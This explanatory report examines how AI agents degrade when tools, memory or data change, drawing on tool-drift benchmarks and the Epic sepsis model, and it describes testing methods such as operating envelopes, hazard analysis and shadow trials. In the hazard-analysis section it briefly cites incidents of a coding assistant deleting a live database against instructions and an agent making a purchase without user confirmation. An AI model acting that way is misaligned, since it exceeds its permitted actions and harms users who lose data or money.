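To see what such changes do to an agent, Liu and colleagues took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model generate 201 tasks, most of which need several tools. Claude Opus 4.5 then played the part of the developers and rewrote the servers' code. In each round it applied one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, tightening the limits on a parameter or rewording a description, while keeping the original functions working. Twelve models attempted the same tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored from 1 to 10 how well each attempt fulfilled the task. These are the scores for six of the twelve (the percentages are simple division):

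| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The top three models started almost level. A buyer who had seen only the scores on the original servers would have had no reason to choose Claude Opus 4.6, which then lost little more than a third as much as the other two. Qwen3.5 9B lost nothing because it did the tasks badly from the start. To avoid rewarding that kind of stability, Liu and colleagues take the three scores for each task u, subtract their standard deviation σ from their mean μ, and average the result over all tasks:

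ECS = (1/|U|) Σᵤ (μᵤ − σᵤ)

On this measure Claude Opus 4.6 gets 6.09, GPT-5.4 gets 5.20 and Qwen3.5 9B gets 3.20.

The score measures the quality of answers, so a 14 per cent drop could mean that many answers got slightly worse or that a few got much worse. It doesn't mean that 14 per cent more tasks failed. The choice of tasks probably also contributed to the drop. The team kept only tasks that looked solvable with the original tools and checked them in trial runs, so any other set of tools was likely to do worse. The same applies to a company whose staff have tuned the agent's instructions to its current tools.

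The drop in performance depended a good deal on the type of change. Adding a tool lowered performance by about 0.96 points, adding one and revising the descriptions of related tools lowered it by 0.90, and rewording a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing superfluous parameters caused no loss. Removing a tool reduced performance by only 0.13 points, but the rewriting model had moved the tool's essential function into another tool, so the agent could still do the work. These values are rough because the team split the loss evenly when a server had undergone several changes.

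Changing a tool's description can lower an agent's performance even when the tool works as before. In one task, a user asks for the morning's high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepts either a place name or a station code. With the original description, the agent entered the city names, received all the trains between the two cities and got full marks. The new description added that another tool can look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes, although city names still worked, and searched for trains between just two stations. It missed the rest, and its score fell to 5. A customer would see only a short list of trains, with no sign that others existed.

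Across the benchmark, errors in planning and interpreting results rose by about 35 per cent among the three leading models, while malformed calls and wrong tool choices did not rise significantly. This fits with the near-perfect robustness to format changes that Rabanser and colleagues found at Princeton. When a date appears in a new format, an agent has to read it differently but can keep its plan, whereas a new tool or hint gives it another decision to make. Robustness to format changes is therefore little evidence that an agent will cope with changes in what its tools do or how it should combine them.

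A language model simulated all these changes. Liu and colleagues compared the simulated code changes with real ones and found them about as similar to real updates as real updates are to each other. That is little evidence about whether they affect agents in the same way. In a more direct check, they tested GPT-5.4 on 50 older versions of real servers. It scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, a difference of 12.3 per cent, which they present as confirmation of the simulated declines. But the older versions came first, so the agent's score on these tasks would have risen as the servers were updated. The result confirms that scores depend on the version of the tools, but it doesn't show that updates usually make tools harder to use.

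### Adding, reorganising and removing capabilities

In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a method called ProEvolve to make larger changes. They represent an online shop as a graph whose nodes are pieces of data, such as an order number, and whose links include the tools that lead from one piece to another. The graph shows which other tools and records must change when part of it is altered. A language model proposes each change and writes the code, and automatic tests filter out versions with broken tools.

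Each shop goes through three changes in a fixed order. The model adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. It then adds shortcuts, such as one call that returns a customer's purchase history in place of several. Finally, it removes or disables some tools. Li and colleagues made 50 such histories, with 200 versions and 3,000 tasks in all. They measured the average share of steps in a conversation at which the agent obtained the information the customer needed:

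| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Adding tools did not generally hurt performance here, in contrast to MCPEvol-Bench. This is probably because Li and colleagues drew new tasks for every version, so the new tools were often useful, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the old tasks, for which a new tool was mostly a distraction. Both situations occur in practice. The second arises, for example, when the airline launches a tool for seat upgrades while the travel company's agent still has old refund requests to settle.

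All five models did worse after the removals than on the version just before. GPT-5 dropped from 0.77 to 0.45 and made more tool calls, 20.6 per conversation compared with 14.9, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Such an agent costs more and achieves less, so a jump in tool calls is a useful warning. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because some of the new tasks may have been harder, although the team kept the same mix of easy, medium and hard tasks. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

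A small pilot used an airline booking system adapted from τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.58 on the original version to 0.27 after the removals, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.35 to 0.49. The pilot included only five histories, too few to show which model an airline should prefer.

Neither study isolates the effect of a new business rule. Li and colleagues plan to add policy changes and shifts in user behaviour. The travel company therefore can't use a percentage from this work to estimate how much performance would fall when it switches from vouchers to cash on 1 March.

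### Experience that goes out of date

In the main MCPEvol-Bench test, the agent had no memory of earlier versions of the tools. Many agents in use keep a memory so that they needn't work out how to call a tool every time, but this memory goes out of date when the tool changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) isolates this effect by giving agents a final task after an earlier task on the same version of a tool, after one on a different version, or with no earlier task. Agents with no experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Experience on the right version raised this to 100 per cent, and experience on the wrong version lowered it to 23 per cent.

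The agents had the information they needed to succeed. In one example, the current tool definition listed a field called "guests", and agents that had not done the earlier task used it correctly. Agents with earlier experience tend to copy what worked last time. The changes included renamed fields, new sets of allowed values and numbers whose meaning was reversed. Real interfaces already differ in these ways. In the documentation and connected servers for Todoist, a task-management application, priority 1 is the highest in some places and priority 4 in others.

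Li and colleagues also tested memory by giving agents either raw records or summaries of earlier work. In seven of ten combinations of model and memory type, average success was lower with memory than without. Qwen3-235B did especially badly after the removals, scoring 0.19 with summaries and 0.36 without memory. Outdated memory may not be the whole explanation, because memory also moved scores by as much as 0.18 on the original version of the shop, before anything had changed. Some of the differences are probably noise or a general effect of longer instructions. *Experience Rot* is stronger evidence because its comparison separates valid from outdated experience.

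These results suggest that testing an update on a fresh copy of an agent can miss failures in the live one. At the travel company, a fresh copy has no memory, so it reads the new definitions and does well. The live agent has six months of remembered calls and may fail on the same requests. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about personal assistants. One update can cause a single failed call for a light user but break several workflows for a heavy user whose assistant has stored old procedures. This is a position paper without an experiment on this point, but the company should still test the update on a copy of the live agent that includes its memory.

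Deleting the memory after every update would be safe, but it would also delete the experience that raised success to 100 per cent. A better solution is to record which version of a tool each memory refers to. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), this is essential but developers rarely do it.

### Silent failures after an update

Removing a tool produces an error message, but other changes can cause silent failures. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in widely used software (Python, Node.js and the database SQLite). After one update, Python's sum function returns a slightly more accurate total, which no longer matches the totals stored in a company's ledger. After another, a program prints "3" where it used to print "Priority.HIGH".

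Each task is to repair a short program so that it does the same job on the new version of the software. The researchers listed possible repairs, ran them all and used hidden tests to find out which were correct. They then measured how many of the wrong repairs would pass the kind of check a company might make before release. When the check used typical inputs, an average of 41.0 per cent of the wrong repairs passed across 52 tasks. When the researchers added one edge case, an input chosen because the release note describes a change that affects it, the share fell to 6.5 per cent. The extra input did not make the check reject any additional correct repairs. For the silent changes alone, 57 per cent of wrong repairs passed without the edge case and 8 per cent passed with it.

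Suppose the travel company's payment supplier updates its tool and introduces a fault in how it rounds amounts in currencies without cents, such as the yen. A hundred test refunds in euros would pass both before and after the update. The release note mentions these currencies, and a single test refund in yen would expose the fault.

The 41 per cent figure applies to a particular list of possible mistakes, and it fell to 27.8 per cent when the researchers made the list longer. How often a wrong repair is released also depends on which model makes it. When repairs were tested only on typical inputs, the small model Qwen3-8B produced 98 wrong repairs that passed in 456 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna produced 22. Adding the edge case to the test reduced these numbers to 24 and 7. In a further test, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from the menu. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes,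 but 48 per cent of its wrong programs that ran without an error passed even when the test included the edge case. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a stronger model's remaining errors can be harder to catch.

Benchmark scores may also be too high because they can miss silent changes. The judge in MCPEvol-Bench was given the task, the agent's steps and the final answer, none of which would have shown that a tool had returned a plausible but wrong fare. Fault injection, in which testers break a tool on purpose, would miss the same problem if it only made calls fail.

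### Older predictive models

Predictive models got worse as data changed long before companies used agents. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tracked their errors as the training data aged. Quality declined over time in 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset, though this figure doesn't measure the size of the declines. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. Two models trained on the same data could also age differently, so the data alone doesn't determine how long a model stays accurate.

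*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis-warning model from Epic Systems in April 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic had abruptly changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the same system at 24 US hospitals, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the remaining patients were probably sicker, but staff still had to respond to them during a crisis.

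This change was in the patients, not in any software. The studies of changing tools leave out such changes, so performance could fall further than their figures show.

### What helps agents adapt

Liu and colleagues tested three additions to GPT-5.4 on the servers that had been through five rounds of changes. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.52 when it planned before acting, to 6.60 with reflection, in which an agent reviews its attempts and tries to correct them, and to 6.71 with a memory of procedures that had worked. The changes had lowered its score by 0.99 points, so the gain from memory was about half of that loss. It's unclear how much the additions helped the agent adapt, because the team didn't test them on the original servers, where they might have raised its score just as much.

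A live agent has to cope with one change after another. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with chains of related tasks in three kinds of work: command-line jobs, successive changes to software projects, and questions about a user's shifting preferences. In one command-line chain, the agent has to put the same web page online each time, but each version changes how it must deploy the page, where the file belongs or who has permission to change it. On average, eight models completed 43.6 per cent of the single command-line tasks but only 21.5 per cent of the whole chains.

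Xu and colleagues take these results as a sign that agents struggle with change, but their main results include no comparison with unchanged tasks, and a chain is harder to complete than a single task even if nothing changes. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8 per cent of the command-line tasks. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have completed about 10 per cent of five-task chains (0.628⁵ ≈ 0.10). It completed 31.8 per cent, so its failures were concentrated in certain chains.

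The team also designed a memory called EvoMem. Most memory systems keep only the latest state and overwrite the rest. This would be a mistake at the travel company if the voucher rule still applied to tickets sold before 1 March. EvoMem keeps the latest state but adds a log of changes. Each entry holds the old content, the new content, the reason for the change and the evidence for it, and the agent retrieves the entries that bear on its current task. The averages, in per cent, were:

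| Kind of work | Single tasks | Single tasks with EvoMem | Chains | Chains with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 43.6 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Software projects | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| User preferences | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

For software projects, the chain figure is the share of a chain that the agent completed before its first failure. The gains from EvoMem are modest and uneven. With it, Kimi K2.6 scored 2.6 points lower on single software tasks, and GLM-5.1 scored 2.9 points lower on preferences. The largest gains came on the command line, where the basic agent had no lasting memory, so some of the benefit may come from having any memory at all. In the software projects, three models broke previously working functions in an average of 6.3 per cent of cases with EvoMem, compared with 9.1 per cent without it.

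Some failures have simpler remedies. *TabAgent* (2026) describes a small classifier that shortlists tools for an agent, partly based on past use. Renaming the tools lowered the classifier's precision by 24 to 43 percentage points when their usage records were lost, but by almost nothing when the records carried over to the new names. A company that renames a tool should also transfer its history. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes that maintainers write down what each stored procedure assumes about its tools, and raise an alarm only when an update breaks one of those assumptions. Staff would then not have to review every change of wording.

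Software can also compare each call with the tool's current definition before sending it. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), a repair step like this corrected failures caused by renamed parameters and outdated examples, without retraining the model. An automatic check could detect most of the mistakes because the calls didn't match the definition. Such a check can't detect a change in what a tool's inputs mean if their format stays the same. For example, a Todoist task with priority 1 is valid whether 1 means most urgent or least urgent, so an agent that assumes the wrong meaning could put an urgent task at the bottom of the list.

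## How can failure conditions be found before the system is relied on?

Benchmarks with altered tools show that change can hurt an agent, but the travel company needs to know which conditions would make its own agent fail. It can start by writing down where the agent is meant to work and what could go wrong there. It can then split its test results by group, alter test cases, test on later data and run the agent on live requests without using the output. Researchers have done much of this for the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning system that Michigan's hospital switched off early in the pandemic, but they did it only after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model.

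### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells software for electronic medical records. Its sepsis model uses those records to give each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed version 1 on 405,000 patient encounters. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the records came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015.

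Epic reported an AUC, the discrimination measure described earlier, of 0.76 to 0.83 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. Guessing would score 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities, left out scores that came too late to warn anyone, and found an AUC of 0.63.

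The counts come from the NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* (the NHLBI is the US heart, lung and blood institute, which supported the study). They cover 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The bottom row is calculated from the share of stays with an alert, 18 per cent:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
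| No sepsis | about 6,100 | about 29,800 | 35,903 |

The model caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93 per cent of stays correctly, compared with about 80 per cent for this model.

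Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is about 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and early warnings for them could be worth many false alarms. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. A different threshold also couldn't have raised the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that matters less to hospitals and patients.

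A later study found a more basic problem. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and these orders go into the record that the model reads. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored version 1 on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, with three different cut-off points:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
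|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer reaches the model through its inputs. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since the record also contains less information of every kind early in a stay. The travel company's archive could have the same fault. If staff order an identity check only when they suspect fraud, an agent that sees the order in an old file will seem good at detecting fraud.

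Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the critical study appeared, and changed its definition of sepsis to the current international one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can train version 2 on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Version 2 did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised the sepsis, so Epic seems to have fixed most of the leakage.

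Many alerts were still false. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

### Stating the operating envelope

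Developers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It can cover types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. A shuttle bus might drive itself only on certain mapped streets, in daylight and below 40 kilometres an hour. An operating envelope does the same for an office workflow. This could be a first version for the travel company's agent:

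| Condition | Inside the envelope | Where the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | One to four passengers, one airline | Booking record |
| Ticket | Sold by the company, never changed before | Booking record |
| Amount | Up to €500 | Calculated refund, before payment |
| Language | English or German | Customer's message |
| Rules | The policy that took effect on 1 March | Version number in the instructions, help page and refund tool |
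| Software | The versions of the model and tools used in the test | Settings and suppliers' version numbers |
| Volume | Up to 600 requests a day | Request counter |

Software has to be able to check each condition before the agent acts. "Simple requests" would not work as a condition, because someone would first have to decide which requests are simple. If a value is missing, the software should treat the request as outside the envelope and escalate it. Volume is limited because the company normally gets about 330 requests a day, and a sudden rise probably means a storm or a strike, when the mix of requests also changes.

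The first version of the envelope is partly guesswork, and test results should change its boundaries. For example, the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 of the sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several conditions. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, which amounts to proposing a narrower envelope.

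A narrow envelope can also make a system look better than it is. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases. An organisation should record both how much of the work falls inside the envelope and how well the system performs there.

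### Listing what could go wrong

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find weak points in a design. They take each step of a process, list the ways it could fail, and describe the effect of each failure. They then rate its severity, its frequency and the difficulty of noticing it, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to decide what to address first. Three rows for the travel company might look like this:

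| Step and failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the ticket: a renamed field returns a blank | The agent refuses a refund it owes | 6 | 3 | 9 | 162 |
| Find the rule: the help page still has the voucher rule | The customer gets a voucher instead of cash | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 |
| Pay: the tool pays but reports a timeout, and the agent tries again | The customer gets the money twice | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |

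The ratings are judgements, and their product can be misleading. A failure that exposes thousands of customers' payment details might get 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of noticing, for a product of 40. That is lower than the product for an occasional double payment. The company should look at every failure with a high severity rating, whatever its product.

FMEA starts from things that break, so it can miss accidents in which every part works. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the actions that control a process. For each action, the analyst asks when it would be harmful to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For "issue the refund", an analyst who asks about timing finds a problem missing from the FMEA table. If the agent pays before the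 airline confirms the cancellation, and the airline then rejects it, the customer has both the money and the seat. By asking about stopping too soon, the analyst also finds that the agent might refund only three members of a family of four.

Staff who handle refunds should do this exercise together with whoever maintains the agent. Accidents elsewhere can suggest failures to consider. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. The travel company could ask which of its agent's tools can take irreversible actions, and whether an instruction is the only thing preventing those actions.

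### Splitting results by group

A list of hazards contains only what people thought of, but test results can reveal groups of cases that nobody suspected. Suppose the agent gets 950 of 1,000 test requests right. Forty of the requests concern tickets that the customer had already changed once, and the agent gets 24 of them right:

| Requests | Number | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket already changed | 40 | 24 | 60% |
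| All others | 960 | 926 | 96.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

If the test has the same mix as the live work, about 400 customers a month will have such a ticket and the agent will get about 160 of their requests wrong. This is why the envelope above excludes tickets that a customer has changed before.

The sepsis model provides a real example. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version 2 in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts:

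| Type of encounter | Encounters | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit, no admission | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 |
| Direct admission | 8,983 | 919 | 0.80 |
| Admission after an operation | 9,704 | 210 | 0.84 |
| All, including 1,397 obstetric admissions | 198,494 | 5,832 | 0.89 |

The overall AUC is higher than the AUC for any group of inpatients. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such patients are fairly easy to score lower than seriously ill ones. But about three-quarters of the sepsis cases were among patients admitted from the emergency department, and the model did much worse on that group. Dutta and colleagues point out that sicker patients are harder to rank because they resemble each other more. A doctor on a ward should still expect the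 performance in the second row, not the overall figure.

Age made a similar difference in another hospital group. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases.

Automatic slice discovery searches for groups of error-prone cases that people tend to miss because they check only the groups they already have in mind. If the cases have recorded attributes, a program can try combinations of them, such as "ticket already changed *and* paid with points", and list those with unusually many errors. For free text or images, it can convert each case into a list of numbers that represents its content, then group cases with similar content and similar kinds of error. A person then looks at a few cases from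 each group to see what they have in common.

These programs miss many problem groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022) tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 groups with known problems, and it identified 36 per cent of them. The programs can also produce false findings. One that tests 200 harmless groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level will report about ten of them as bad. Estimates for small groups are also rough. If the agent succeeds in 24 of 40 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 74 per cent. The company should therefore collect fresh cases from any suspicious group before it changes the envelope.

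### Altering inputs, tools and rules on purpose

Some conditions won't appear in the archive, so the company has to create them. Each row of the hazard analysis can become a test. To test for the double payment, the tester makes the dummy payment tool record a payment and then report a timeout. The agent passes if it checks whether the payment went through before it tries again.

Many alterations should leave the right answer unchanged, such as rewording a message or reordering the fields in a booking record. Others should change it, such as moving a sale date from 28 February to 2 March, raising a fare above the limit, or replacing one sentence of the policy. An agent that ignores details would pass a test made only of the first kind, because it would give the same answer every time.

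The tester also has to decide what caused a change in the data, since a renamed field can look like a switch to cheaper fares. If customers are buying cheaper tickets, the tester should sample more real requests with non-refundable tickets, each with its own correct answer. If the field is broken, the tester should blank it in existing requests and keep the original answers, because the customers' rights haven't changed.

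Leest and colleagues measured what happens when testers confuse the two. Their model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, partly from how much they listen. In one simulation customers listened less, and in another a data fault recorded zero activity for half of them. The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. These are the average errors of the estimates:

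| What really happened | Estimate assumes that customers changed | Estimate assumes that the recording changed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records lost their activity data | 0.16 | 0.05 |

With the wrong assumption, both estimates were worse than simply assuming that the model performed as before.

A language model can write many more test requests than staff could. *ToolFuzz* (2025) generates requests for an agent's tools and looks for those that crash a tool or lead to a wrong answer. The travel company could have a model play customers who change their minds halfway, give two booking numbers or argue about the rules. Someone still has to confirm the right answer for each failure, because the generated request may be impossible or ambiguous. The number of failures is also a poor guide to how often the agent will fail in use, because the generator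 looks for requests that cause problems, unlike most real customers. Thirty failures in 5,000 generated requests, for example, don't imply a failure rate of 0.6 per cent in use.

### Testing on later data

Developers commonly divide an archive at random, using perhaps 80 per cent of the cases to build a system and the rest to test it. This makes the system look better than it will be in use. Suppose a storm in January produced 800 similar requests. A random split puts about 640 in the building set and 160 in the test set. Staff adjust the agent's instructions until it handles the 640, and it then does well on the other 160. The next storm may close different airports and involve an airline with different rules, but the test contains nothing like it. Test results are also misleadingly good when a customer's first message is in the building set and the follow-up is in the test set.

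A split by date is closer to real use. The company builds and tunes the agent on requests from January to September and tests it on those from October to December. It should keep all messages about one booking on the same side of the split. It also needs the records as they stood when each request arrived, to avoid the leakage found in the sepsis model.

A model can do well on such a test. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on encounters from March to August 2024. Its AUC of 0.89 was slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported for its own three sites, and they detected no decline over the test period. But neither period includes September to December, so the study didn't measure how the model performs in autumn or early winter.

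The 2021 study of version 1 also used later data than the model's developers had. But the hospital and the definition of sepsis were different too, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63 was due to the age of the data.

### Systems that tie on the test

Two systems can have the same test score and still behave differently after a change. Suppose only one airline sold refundable tickets through the travel company last year. One candidate agent decides refunds by the fare code and another by the name of the airline. Both get every archived request right. When a second airline starts selling refundable tickets, only the first agent still gets every request right. More cases from last year wouldn't help choose between the agents, because both rules give the same answer in all of them.

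D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the starting values of the model's parameters. The models did almost equally well on ordinary test cases, but their performance varied on cases altered to resemble conditions in use. For example, models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

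The experiments used trained prediction models. A company that buys an agent usually can't retrain it with another random seed, but it can compare agents from different vendors, or the same agent with two sets of instructions. It can run both on recent or altered requests, and staff can then examine only the cases where the results differ. They don't need to know the right answers in advance. This check will miss cases where both make the same mistake.

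### Running a shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the system handles live cases while staff work as usual, and nobody uses its output. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital's software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Such a trial tests the system on the real mix of cases and with the real data connections, including delays and missing values that archived data may not show.

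Testing a system silently, without showing staff its alerts, also keeps it from influencing the outcomes used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the sepsis model while it was sending alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts may have made the model look more accurate. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

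Shadow trials are harder to run for agents than for risk scores because agents take actions. The travel company's agent needs to read live bookings, but its payments and changes have to go to a dummy system. After its first action, the dummy booking no longer matches the real one. If the agent asks the customer a question, nobody answers, so either a simulated customer has to take over or the run has to end. The trial therefore best tests how the agent interprets the request and what it decides to do first.

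Staff then compare the agent's decisions with those their colleagues made. They should review disagreements without knowing which decision was the agent's, and check a sample of agreements, since the agent and the colleague may both have followed an outdated rule. A situation that occurs once in a thousand requests will appear only about ten times in a month of 10,000, so the altered test cases are still needed.

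The trial should also measure workload as staff experience it. Tuttle and colleagues studied version 2 in silent mode at three Boston-area hospitals, without training it on local records. The model raised six false alerts for each true one when judged once per hospital stay, but 24 when judged on every prediction during the stay. The AUC was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second. Other studies of version 2 found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over similar periods, so the 0.62 may partly reflect how it was calculated and the lack of local training. When the researchers simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell further, to 0.53, because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

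A shadow trial can't show whether people do better work with the system than without it. To find that out, an organisation has to let people use the output. Even a mediocre predictor might help if it prompts staff to look at a patient they would have overlooked. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports a study at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland which found that patients got antibiotics sooner with Epic's warning system. Dutta and colleagues cite a hospital that found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced alerts from version 1. They consider this result open to bias because the study compared patients before and after the change and relied on billing codes.

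### Conditions nobody thought of

All these methods depend on someone's choice of conditions, attributes or dates. If no test case involves a bankrupt airline and nobody lists bankruptcy as a hazard, the agent's score doesn't measure how well it handles one. Testers may stop finding failures only because they haven't thought of the conditions that would cause more.

The envelope should therefore list what the agent may handle and exclude everything else. A list of forbidden cases would let through any request nobody had anticipated. Under the travel company's envelope, a request about a new rail-and-fly product goes to staff because the booking doesn't fit the permitted types, even though no rule mentions trains.

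Under some new conditions, every recorded attribute still looks normal. After an airline goes bankrupt, the bookings still show one airline, two passengers and a refund of €200, but the money may now have to come from an insolvency administrator. General limits offer some protection against such conditions. In 2019, probably nobody would have included a pandemic in the envelope of a sepsis model, but a limit on the number of alerts per patient could have revealed that something had changed. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh argues that hospitals need a way to anticipate and handle periods of high alert volume. The travel company's limit of 600 requests a day works in the same way, and a cap on the agent's total daily payouts would limit the loss from a fault that no test had found.

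## How reliable is reliable enough?

Once the travel company knows how often its agent is right, and on which requests, it has to decide whether that is good enough. A round figure such as 99 per cent is a poor target because it isn't based on how well staff do the work now. If staff get 97 per cent of refunds right and the agent gets 98 per cent right, a company that rejects the agent for missing a 99 per cent target keeps the less accurate process.

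### The present process

The company therefore needs to measure its staff the same way it measures the agent. Experienced employees can grade a sample of past decisions using the same definition of success, without knowing who made them. They can't grade against the recorded outcomes, because those are the staff's own decisions and staff would automatically score 100 per cent.

An AI agent can do more harm than staff who make errors at the same rate. Staff misread different requests on different days, and a colleague may notice. An agent with a wrong rule can repeat one mistake several hundred times before anybody complains, and the company then has to contact several hundred customers.

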